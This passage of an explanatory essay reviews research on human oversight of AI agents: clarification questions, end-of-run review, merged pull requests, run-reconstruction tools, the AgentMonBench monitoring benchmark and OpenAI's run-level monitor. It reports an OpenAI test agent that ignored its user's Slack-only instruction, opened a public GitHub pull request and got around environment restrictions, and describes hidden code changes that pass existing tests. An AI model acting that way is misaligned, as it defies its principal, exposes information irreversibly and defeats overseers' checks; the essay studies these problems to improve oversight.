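The sum on the left covers the branches that SteER predicts the user will drop. A branch has more value if it seems to match her interests, explores a neglected angle or is likely to provide new information. On the right, *C* is the base cost of an interruption, and the tolerance is roughly the number of questions she is willing to answer, divided evenly among the main directions.

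If she will tolerate three questions and there are three main directions, each direction has a tolerance of one. With a base cost of 0.7, the first pause in a direction costs 0.7 and the second costs 1.4. While researching running costs, SteER predicts that she will drop two branches, one on office buildings and one on the history of electricity prices. Each branch would cost 0.8 and has a value of 0.3, so a pause would gain 1.0, or 0.5 for each branch. That is enough to justify a first pause in this direction, at 0.7, but not a second, at 1.4.

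Under the rule, a pause's only benefit is the work it avoids. A fact that the user hasn't mentioned, such as the protected status of her house, adds nothing to the left side unless it makes some branch look unnecessary. So SteER might only by chance give her an opportunity to mention it.

Ai and colleagues compared SteER with two open-source systems and a research model from OpenAI on 200 questions. Each question came with an invented user and a checklist of five to eight points that this user would want in the report. A language model scored each report's "alignment", meaning how fully it covered the checklist. SteER started with only the first sentence of the user's description.

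| System | Alignment, given the first sentence | Alignment, given the full description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 74.59 | 79.48 |
| Open Deep Research | 69.79 | 77.20 |
| OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research | 72.73 | 75.72 |
| SteER | 85.70 | – |

SteER's advertised gain of up to 22.80% is relative to Open Deep Research when both were given the same first sentence. The gain was about 18% over OpenAI's model and 7.83% over the best baseline, which had the full description.

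In these tests, a language model played the user and answered SteER's questions. It had the same checklist that the judge used for scoring. It chose directions that matched the checklist and proposed new ones when a point was missing, so its answers in effect gave SteER hints about what would be scored. Real users may not know what they want at the start, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that users may also contradict themselves or stop answering the questions.

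The only human participants were twelve graduate students, who compared finished reports on 20 of the questions and preferred SteER's in 86% to 90% of judgments about alignment. This supports the automatic scores, but the students were judging on behalf of the invented users and never had to deal with an interruption. *Interaction as Intelligence* reports a user study in which another interactive system for research improved ease of collaboration by up to 27.7% over a competitor. The interactive system also organises its working memory in a new way, so the improvement may not come from human intervention alone.

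### How often Claude Code asks

The evidence is contradictory on whether agents ask real users for help more often than users interrupt them. Anthropic found that, on complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse in SWE-chat, where Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

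Anthropic's result is easy to misquote because its article uses "more than twice as often" for two different comparisons. The body compares Claude Code's questions on the most complex tasks with its questions on the simplest ones. The summary, which CFA UK, a body for investment professionals, reposted on its site, compares questions with interruptions on the most complex tasks. Both statements can be true. Cosmic, a software company, gives rates of 16.4% for questions and 7.1% for interruptions on those tasks, a ratio of 2.3, but these percentages are second-hand because Anthropic's text doesn't include them.

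The two datasets roughly agree about interruptions, so the disagreement is mostly about questions.

Task difficulty explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The 16.4% covers only the most complex tasks, while SWE-chat's figure is an average over all tasks. But if the rate on the simplest tasks had been as low as 3%, Anthropic could have said that Claude Code asked five times as often on the most complex ones.

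The users differ too. The most common type among SWE-chat's open-source developers is the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects the agent meticulously. The agent may have fewer questions to ask such users.

Product changes are another possible explanation, since Anthropic's data end in early 2026 and SWE-chat continues to September. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes an instruction that Claude Code produced when asked why it kept going off in unapproved directions. According to the instruction, the user "cannot answer questions mid-task", so asking would block the work. But a model may describe its own instructions inaccurately. Baumann and colleagues also describe the pattern in SWE-chat as stable over time, which is evidence against a sudden change during 2026.

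How stops are classified may matter most, because Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude stops itself is broad. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather test results or diagnostic information in 21%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval in 11%. Only 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. If the same shares applied to the most complex tasks, counting only those clarifying stops would reduce the 16.4% figure to about 2%.

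A stop at a finished plan can also be counted as either an interruption by the user or a question from the agent. In SWE-chat, interruptions that came just as the agent had finished a plan make up about 0.7% of all turns. If they were counted as stops by the agent, and the dataset doesn't already count them as questions, interruptions would fall from 4.5% to about 3.8% of turns, and questions would rise to about the same level. Including plans that users accepted would raise the agent's share further. The finding that people interrupt more often than Claude Code asks therefore depends on how stops at finished plans are counted.

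Neither rate measures whether the questions were useful. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode might affect the count.

### Questions that nobody is there to answer

The main objection to planned pauses is that an unattended agent may sit idle for hours. For example, a user launches an hour-long run at one o'clock and leaves until four. At ten past one, the agent stops to ask whether the outside walls can be insulated. She answers at four, and the report is ready at ten to five. Without the question, the report would have been ready when she returned, though it might have been wrong.

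One option is for the agent to ask its questions before the user leaves. In *IDRBench*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested when questions help most. They shortened detailed research requests, then let agents ask about the missing details. Agents could ask up to one round of questions during planning, three during the research and one before writing. A language model answered the questions, using an existing report as a guide to what the user wanted. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the new report matched the existing one.

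| When the agent could ask | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 73.71 | 53.49 |
| During planning | 75.78 | 62.31 |
| During research | 75.27 | 57.69 |
| Before writing | 74.26 | 55.18 |
| At all three stages | 78.39 | 63.23 |

Planning was the best single stage for asking questions with both models, even though it allowed fewer rounds than the research stage. Asking only during planning gave Llama about 90% of the benefit of asking throughout, but gave Gemini only 44%. These figures come from 30 tasks, with details deliberately removed from the requests, so there was always something worth asking about.

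Questions didn't always help. Across seven models and 100 tasks, the score rose in 74.4% of cases and fell in 19.9%. The researchers did not repeat the runs, so some of the falls may be ordinary variation. When two people answered Gemini's questions on ten tasks, the average score rose by 5.5 points, compared with 7.2 for simulated answers. This small test suggests that the benefit is real but somewhat smaller than simulated answers indicate.

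Some questions only come up during the research. The agent may discover at ten past one that a grant depends on the type of wall, which it couldn't have known to ask about at one. It could then state an assumption, such as that the walls can be insulated, and finish the report at two. If the assumption is right, the user has her answer when she returns at four. If it is wrong and the agent can go back to the point where the question arose, the corrected report is ready at ten to five, the same time as if the agent had waited for her.

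In this example, continuing never makes her wait longer. It may waste 50 minutes of machine time, and it works only if she notices the assumption. Listing the assumption may not be enough, since participants in the Magentic-UI study often missed wrong answers even when the assumptions were laid out. A request at the top of the report to confirm one fact would probably be harder to miss than an entry in a long list.

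The agent could also work on another part while it waits. The sections on grants for heat pumps and on noise don't depend on the walls. If they take 30 of the remaining 50 minutes, the agent can finish them before it has to stop, and the report is ready at twenty past four. None of this work is wasted if the answer is unexpected, but the approach helps only when parts of the task don't depend on the answer.

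Products can combine these approaches by limiting how long the agent waits. Pimcore's *Interactive Input*, a guide to a business software product, describes a tool that lets an agent ask a question and pause until the user answers or the time runs out. After five minutes without a reply, the agent could go on with its best guess. It would also help to make replying easier, as in Anthropic's *agent view*, where a user can check a background session and answer without opening the whole conversation.

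The right delay depends on how quickly users answer, which research on pausing has mostly ignored. The checkpoint model assumes the user is present, SteER counts how many interruptions the user will tolerate, and Feng and colleagues count rounds and words. None of them includes the hours an agent might spend waiting. Guessing is usually better than waiting when an agent is writing a research report, but when it is about to rename a field in a shared database, a wrong guess may do much more harm than a three-hour wait.

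## What these habits imply about where oversight happens

People who write about agents often reason that human oversight has moved to the end of the run, because users seldom stop or watch long runs but do judge the results. If that is right, companies should focus on the screen where users review finished work and worry less about stop buttons and progress logs.

The claim about stopping is plausible, but nobody has published a cancellation rate for background runs. In interactive sessions, users interrupt roughly 5% to 9% of turns. The evidence on whether people watch their agents is mixed. Ten of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed often did, while a group of developers at Microsoft and elsewhere rarely did.

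Even if all the observations were true, they wouldn't show that oversight has moved to the end of a run. That conclusion leaves out what people do before launch, and it holds only if judging a result means checking it. "Moved" also implies that people now do more at the end than they used to. Anthropic's staff intervened less often per session over the second half of 2025, but the company didn't report whether they reviewed finished work more carefully.

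### What 17 developers do before, during and after a run

The most detailed account of these habits is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which Microsoft researchers published in June 2026. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day. The developers described four forms of oversight.

| Form | What developers did | How much they relied on it |
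|---|---|---|
| Prior control | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete | All saw a need for limits, but some kept the default settings |
| Joint planning | Revised the plan with the agent, split up the task, wrote the crucial piece of code themselves | Some put a lot of work into it to save reviewing later |
| Live monitoring | Glanced at the log, noticed unusually long runs, stopped or redirected the agent | Rarely |
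| Later review | Compared old and new code, ran tests, asked for repairs | They discussed this form the most |

Prior control and joint planning both take place before the agent starts the main work. They may also partly explain why the developers did so little live monitoring. The developers split large tasks into small ones, so their agents' work was quick and mostly simple, which left little to monitor. The researchers offer this explanation only as a hypothesis.

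Later review was often not very thorough. Developers treated a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as evidence that the code was correct. They skimmed files and summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the agent in unfamiliar areas, where even reading every line is a weak check if the reader can't tell good code from bad. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

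The researchers describe these shortcuts as bounded rationality rather than laziness. Bounded rationality means settling for a good-enough decision when time and knowledge are limited. The developers adjusted their effort to the task. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

The small tasks limit what the study can show about runs that last for hours. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the company that employed the researchers, and most came from well-funded firms where the cost of running agents hardly mattered. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, so the questions helped shape the categories. Later review came up most often, but this doesn't show that it took the most time or caught the most mistakes.

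### What a merge without feedback shows

Public pull requests show the end of the process without relying on people's descriptions of their own habits. Peralta and colleagues found no visible feedback loop in 79.1% of the merged agent pull requests they read, meaning they saw no sign that the agent had revised its work after feedback or that a reviewer had added commits.

| Agent | Merged requests read | No visible feedback loop |
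|---|---|---|
| Codex | 167 | 165 (99%) |
| Devin | 107 | 74 (69%) |
| Copilot | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Cursor | 33 | 30 (91%) |
| Claude Code | 8 | 8 of 8 |
| All | 364 | 288 (79%) |

Codex accounts for nearly half of the sample, and the overall share falls to 62% without it. Some of the gap between Codex and Copilot may come from repairs made before a request opened, which leave no public record.

The 79% figure doesn't show that people merged requests without reading them, since a reviewer who reads everything and finds no fault can leave the same record as one who reads nothing. Peralta and colleagues tried to remove requests without human comments before they drew the sample, so someone had probably commented on most of these. They didn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing. They also didn't examine human-written requests, so we can't tell from the study whether 79% is unusually high.

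Suppose 100 requests arrive and 21 contain a fault that a careful reviewer would notice. She sends those 21 back for repair and eventually merges all 100, so 79% show no feedback loop. A careless reviewer could produce the same figure if 50 requests were faulty and she noticed only the 21 most obvious faults. To tell these reviewers apart, researchers would need to know how many of the merged requests still contained faults.

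### Reconstructing a long run

A user who reviews a long run may still be unable to work out what the agent decided. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and engineers whose runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. All 12 had difficulty reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why, although nine typically spent at least an hour making sense of a run.

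One researcher found by accident that the agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. Another discovered that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, and noticed only because someone who knew the field could see that the result was suspicious. A researcher confirmed that the agent had followed its plan, but later found a coding error that affected the result. Checking the plan was not enough because the plan didn't contain the mistake.

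Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, an interface that displays a run as a branching tree of the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers each reviewed two finished runs, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer. The runs had taken 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants had 20 minutes for each review, or about seven seconds per item.

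That is too little time to read everything, but these people usually read selectively outside the study too. Thirteen of the 14 said they usually skimmed and focused on what looked important, and only two said they read a run's outputs from beginning to end. Seven said they got more output than they could fully review.

Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for helping them understand the agent's decisions, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary interface. The ordinary log contained the same rejected and postponed directions, but people often couldn't find them. A company can therefore keep a complete record of a run without making the run practical to review.

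These are participants' own ratings, though, and they don't show that Atlas users caught more mistakes. Some participants found the two interfaces about equally useful for judging whether the findings answered the research question. In the Magentic-UI study, a clearer display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors, so the high ratings should be treated with caution.

### Choices the user never sees

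Some decisions are especially hard to review because the agent never mentions them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether language models can find such decisions for the user. It contains three sets of 100 examples from software engineering.

| Set | How the researchers made it | What the model has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They deleted requirements from a task description | Important behaviour in the code that the description no longer covers |
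| SilentSwap | They changed five behaviours in each program without causing any existing test to fail | Code that contradicts the description |
| FeedbackTrace | They cut off real SWE-chat sessions before a user's objection | The decision that the user went on to question |

A SilentSwap program might originally count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. The altered version also accepts answers with a similar meaning. All the old tests still pass, so a developer who relied on them would miss that the program's scores now measure something else. The researchers designed the changes to have this effect, so the examples don't show how often agents make such changes in ordinary work.

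The eight models tested on the benchmark missed many of these decisions. Their average scores for locating the altered code in SilentSwap ranged from 0.17 to 0.51 out of 1. On the real sessions in FeedbackTrace, they pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of cases. Sun and colleagues raised this range to 37% to 61% by organising the material into a graph that links each behaviour to its supporting evidence.

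Longer records made the task harder. For three of the models, the average share of FeedbackTrace cases with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third. Even with the graph, performance on the longest records was only about 53%.

These results don't measure how well people would do. A user knows what she meant to ask for, which gives her an advantage, but she is unlikely to read tens of thousands of words with equal attention. FeedbackTrace also contains only decisions that a real user eventually questioned, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may be even harder to find.

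Sun and colleagues also added automatic reviews to Codex and tried them on five research tasks adapted from known problems. Codex disclosed the central problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. In one task, data reserved for testing a model had leaked into its training, which made the model's score appear to improve. In another, a check of an online service had passed using saved responses, without contacting the service.

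Five selected cases can't establish a success rate, but they show how a user could have something specific to judge at the end of a run. A statement such as "The service check used saved responses" is much easier to act on than a log with the same fact on page 40.

### Reviewing some records and skipping the rest

When there are too many records to read, someone has to choose which to review. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of this kind of work, in which eight university tutors reviewed conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The records were chats rather than agent runs, and the tutors had not started the conversations.

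Asynchronous oversight means reviewing records afterwards. In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system work and can step in immediately. The 159 students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, more than the tutors could have followed live. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. If each interaction was one conversation and no two tutors chose the same one, that minimum would cover 480 conversations in 12 weeks, or about 19% of the total.

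The tutors could skip most records and read the rest when it suited them. In the ninth week, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose conversations by features such as length, and tutors valued this control. Live monitoring offers less freedom, and long uneventful periods make it hard to stay alert.

Selective review is much better at finding repeated faults than isolated ones. If a reviewer reads 20 of 100 records at random, she has about a 90% chance of seeing a fault that appears in ten of them, but only a 20% chance of seeing one that appears in a single record. A company can learn a lot from such a sample about how to improve its agent, but reviewing other people's reports doesn't protect a user who needs one particular report to be right.

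The tutors also called the work "tedious" and "like a chore", and they couldn't tell whether their comments made any difference. The researchers used the tutors' feedback to change the assistant only once during the study. The tutors also had no agreed standard, so their judgments varied. One tutor noticed treating something as a problem in one chat and taking the opposite view in another.

A user who reviews her own run has a stronger reason to pay attention, because she needs the result and can see whether a correction worked. Someone a company employs to check hundreds of runs would be closer to the tutors' position. Better filters and more feedback could help, but much of the work would still be repetitive.

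### Effects that remain after a result is rejected

The student had probably already read a misleading explanation by the time a tutor found it. Agents can cause a similar problem whenever their actions affect anything besides the result they return.

Suppose the heat pump user asks her agent to get quotes as part of its research. The agent emails six installers, gives them her address and tells them she is ready to buy. When the report arrives, she sees that it assumes external insulation, so she discards it. The installers still have her address, and some start phoning her.

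| Fault | What rejecting the result achieves | What could prevent the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong running costs in a report | She avoids relying on them, if she notices | Careful review at the end |
| Faulty code on a separate branch | It stays out of the main code | Careful review before merging |
| Email to the wrong people | It doesn't recall the message | Permission to draft emails but not send them |
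| Changed records in a shared database | It doesn't restore them | Read-only access, or a separate copy |
| Public post with private information | She can delete it, but others may have copies | No permission to post publicly |

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal test in which an agent worked on a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent found a substantial improvement. Its user had told it to share results only in Slack, a workplace chat service, but it followed the challenge's instructions instead and opened a public pull request on GitHub.

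OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record-setting entries cite the closed request. A study of pull requests would count it only as unmerged. The disclosure seems to have done little damage here, but if the request had exposed a customer's private data, closing it could not have made that data private again.

Later review can't prevent such effects because they happen before it begins, but limits set beforehand can, even when no one is watching. Limits can also turn an immediate action into a result the user can reject. If the agent can write an email but not send it, the user returns to a draft. A pull request does the same for code, as long as opening it does no harm in itself.

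An agent may get around the limits set for it, as the one in OpenAI's account did with the restrictions on its environment. The people who set limits may also fail to anticipate a harmful combination of permitted actions. OpenAI explains that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome the user would never approve. Asking the user to approve every step might not reveal this.

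After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. If she is away, the run stays paused, so the suspicious action doesn't go ahead.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This is encouraging, but it comes from the model's maker and includes no detection rate. OpenAI also says that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions. In AgentMonBench, models often missed important decisions even when they were given the record, which is another reason not to rely on monitoring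 alone.

The timing of an alert matters as much as its accuracy. If an agent asks for approval after an irreversible action, the request is "notification rather than control", as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) puts it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes two ways to ask in time. An application can require approval for actions named in advance, or software can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. It also warns that people review less well when requests come too often, which is a reason to save compulsory approvals for actions with serious or permanent effects.

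Choosing an agent's permissions is human oversight even if the user never looks at the run again. An automatic monitor also relies on people to decide what it looks for and respond to its alerts. When an agent can send emails, change shared data or post publicly, human decisions are most useful before launch or during the run, because oversight only at the end couldn't prevent these effects.

### Trust, neglect or a sensible use of attention

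Low cancellation rates could reflect justified trust. Users may let runs finish because the agent usually does good work and they have learned which tasks it can handle. The 12 people whom Suh and colleagues interviewed all delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant, and less when they couldn't. One became less willing to delegate long tasks after a bad experience. People should adjust their trust to evidence in this way, but they can only account for mistakes they discover. The researcher who found the wrong sample limit by accident might otherwise have kept trusting the agent.

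*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives reasons to suspect neglect, arguing that extended use of AI weakens the attention and skills people need to oversee it. Users who approve request after request may stop reading them, and developers who no longer write code may find it harder to spot errors. Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice but still has to step in when something difficult goes wrong.

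Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to assess the work as it happens. They recognise that nobody can follow everything an agent does, so they propose well-placed interruptions and displays that help users reorient themselves. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation and AI. It makes neglect a credible explanation but doesn't show how common neglect is among people who launch background runs.

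People may also be dividing their attention sensibly. As the earlier calculation showed, a check during the run can take more attention than it saves. The developer who read every line of important code and the one who let an agent work freely on a prototype both fit this explanation. But to divide their attention well, people need some idea of how often the agent fails and how much harm a missed mistake would do. Someone who has never discovered the agent's hidden errors may underestimate both.

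Cancellation rates alone can't separate these explanations, but they predict different things about faults and about how people respond to risk.

| Observation | Justified trust | Neglect | Sensible division of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in results that people used | Few | Many, including serious ones | Mostly minor ones |
| Checking when a mistake would cost more | May stay low if the agent is very reliable | Stays low | Increases |
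| Checking when the agent becomes less reliable | Increases once users see evidence of it | Stays low | Increases, mostly for important work |

Independent experts could measure the faults in the first row by examining a random sample of results that people had used. The sample would need to include results that nobody had complained about. A user who rarely checked might have good reason to trust the agent if only one in 100 results contained a serious fault, but that habit would be much harder to defend if 20 did.

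A company could also plant harmless faults in finished test results, with the users' prior consent. Suppose each user reviews ten faulty results for important work and ten for minor work. A user who catches eight faults in the important work and two in the minor work is probably directing their attention sensibly, while one who catches two in each may be neglecting the work or unable to recognise the faults.

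Records of what users opened and how long they spent reading would help separate those possibilities. Participants in the Magentic-UI study missed nearly half of the wrong answers even though they were trying to find them. A user who reads a result for 20 minutes and still misses the fault needs better evidence or more expertise, and telling her to pay more attention would not solve the problem.

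For actions with outside effects, researchers would also need to know when each check took place. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, whether they recover, and how much time and mental effort this takes. A user who finds an unwanted email in the log an hour after the agent sent it has detected the mistake, but only a limit, an alert or a person acting before it was sent could have prevented it.
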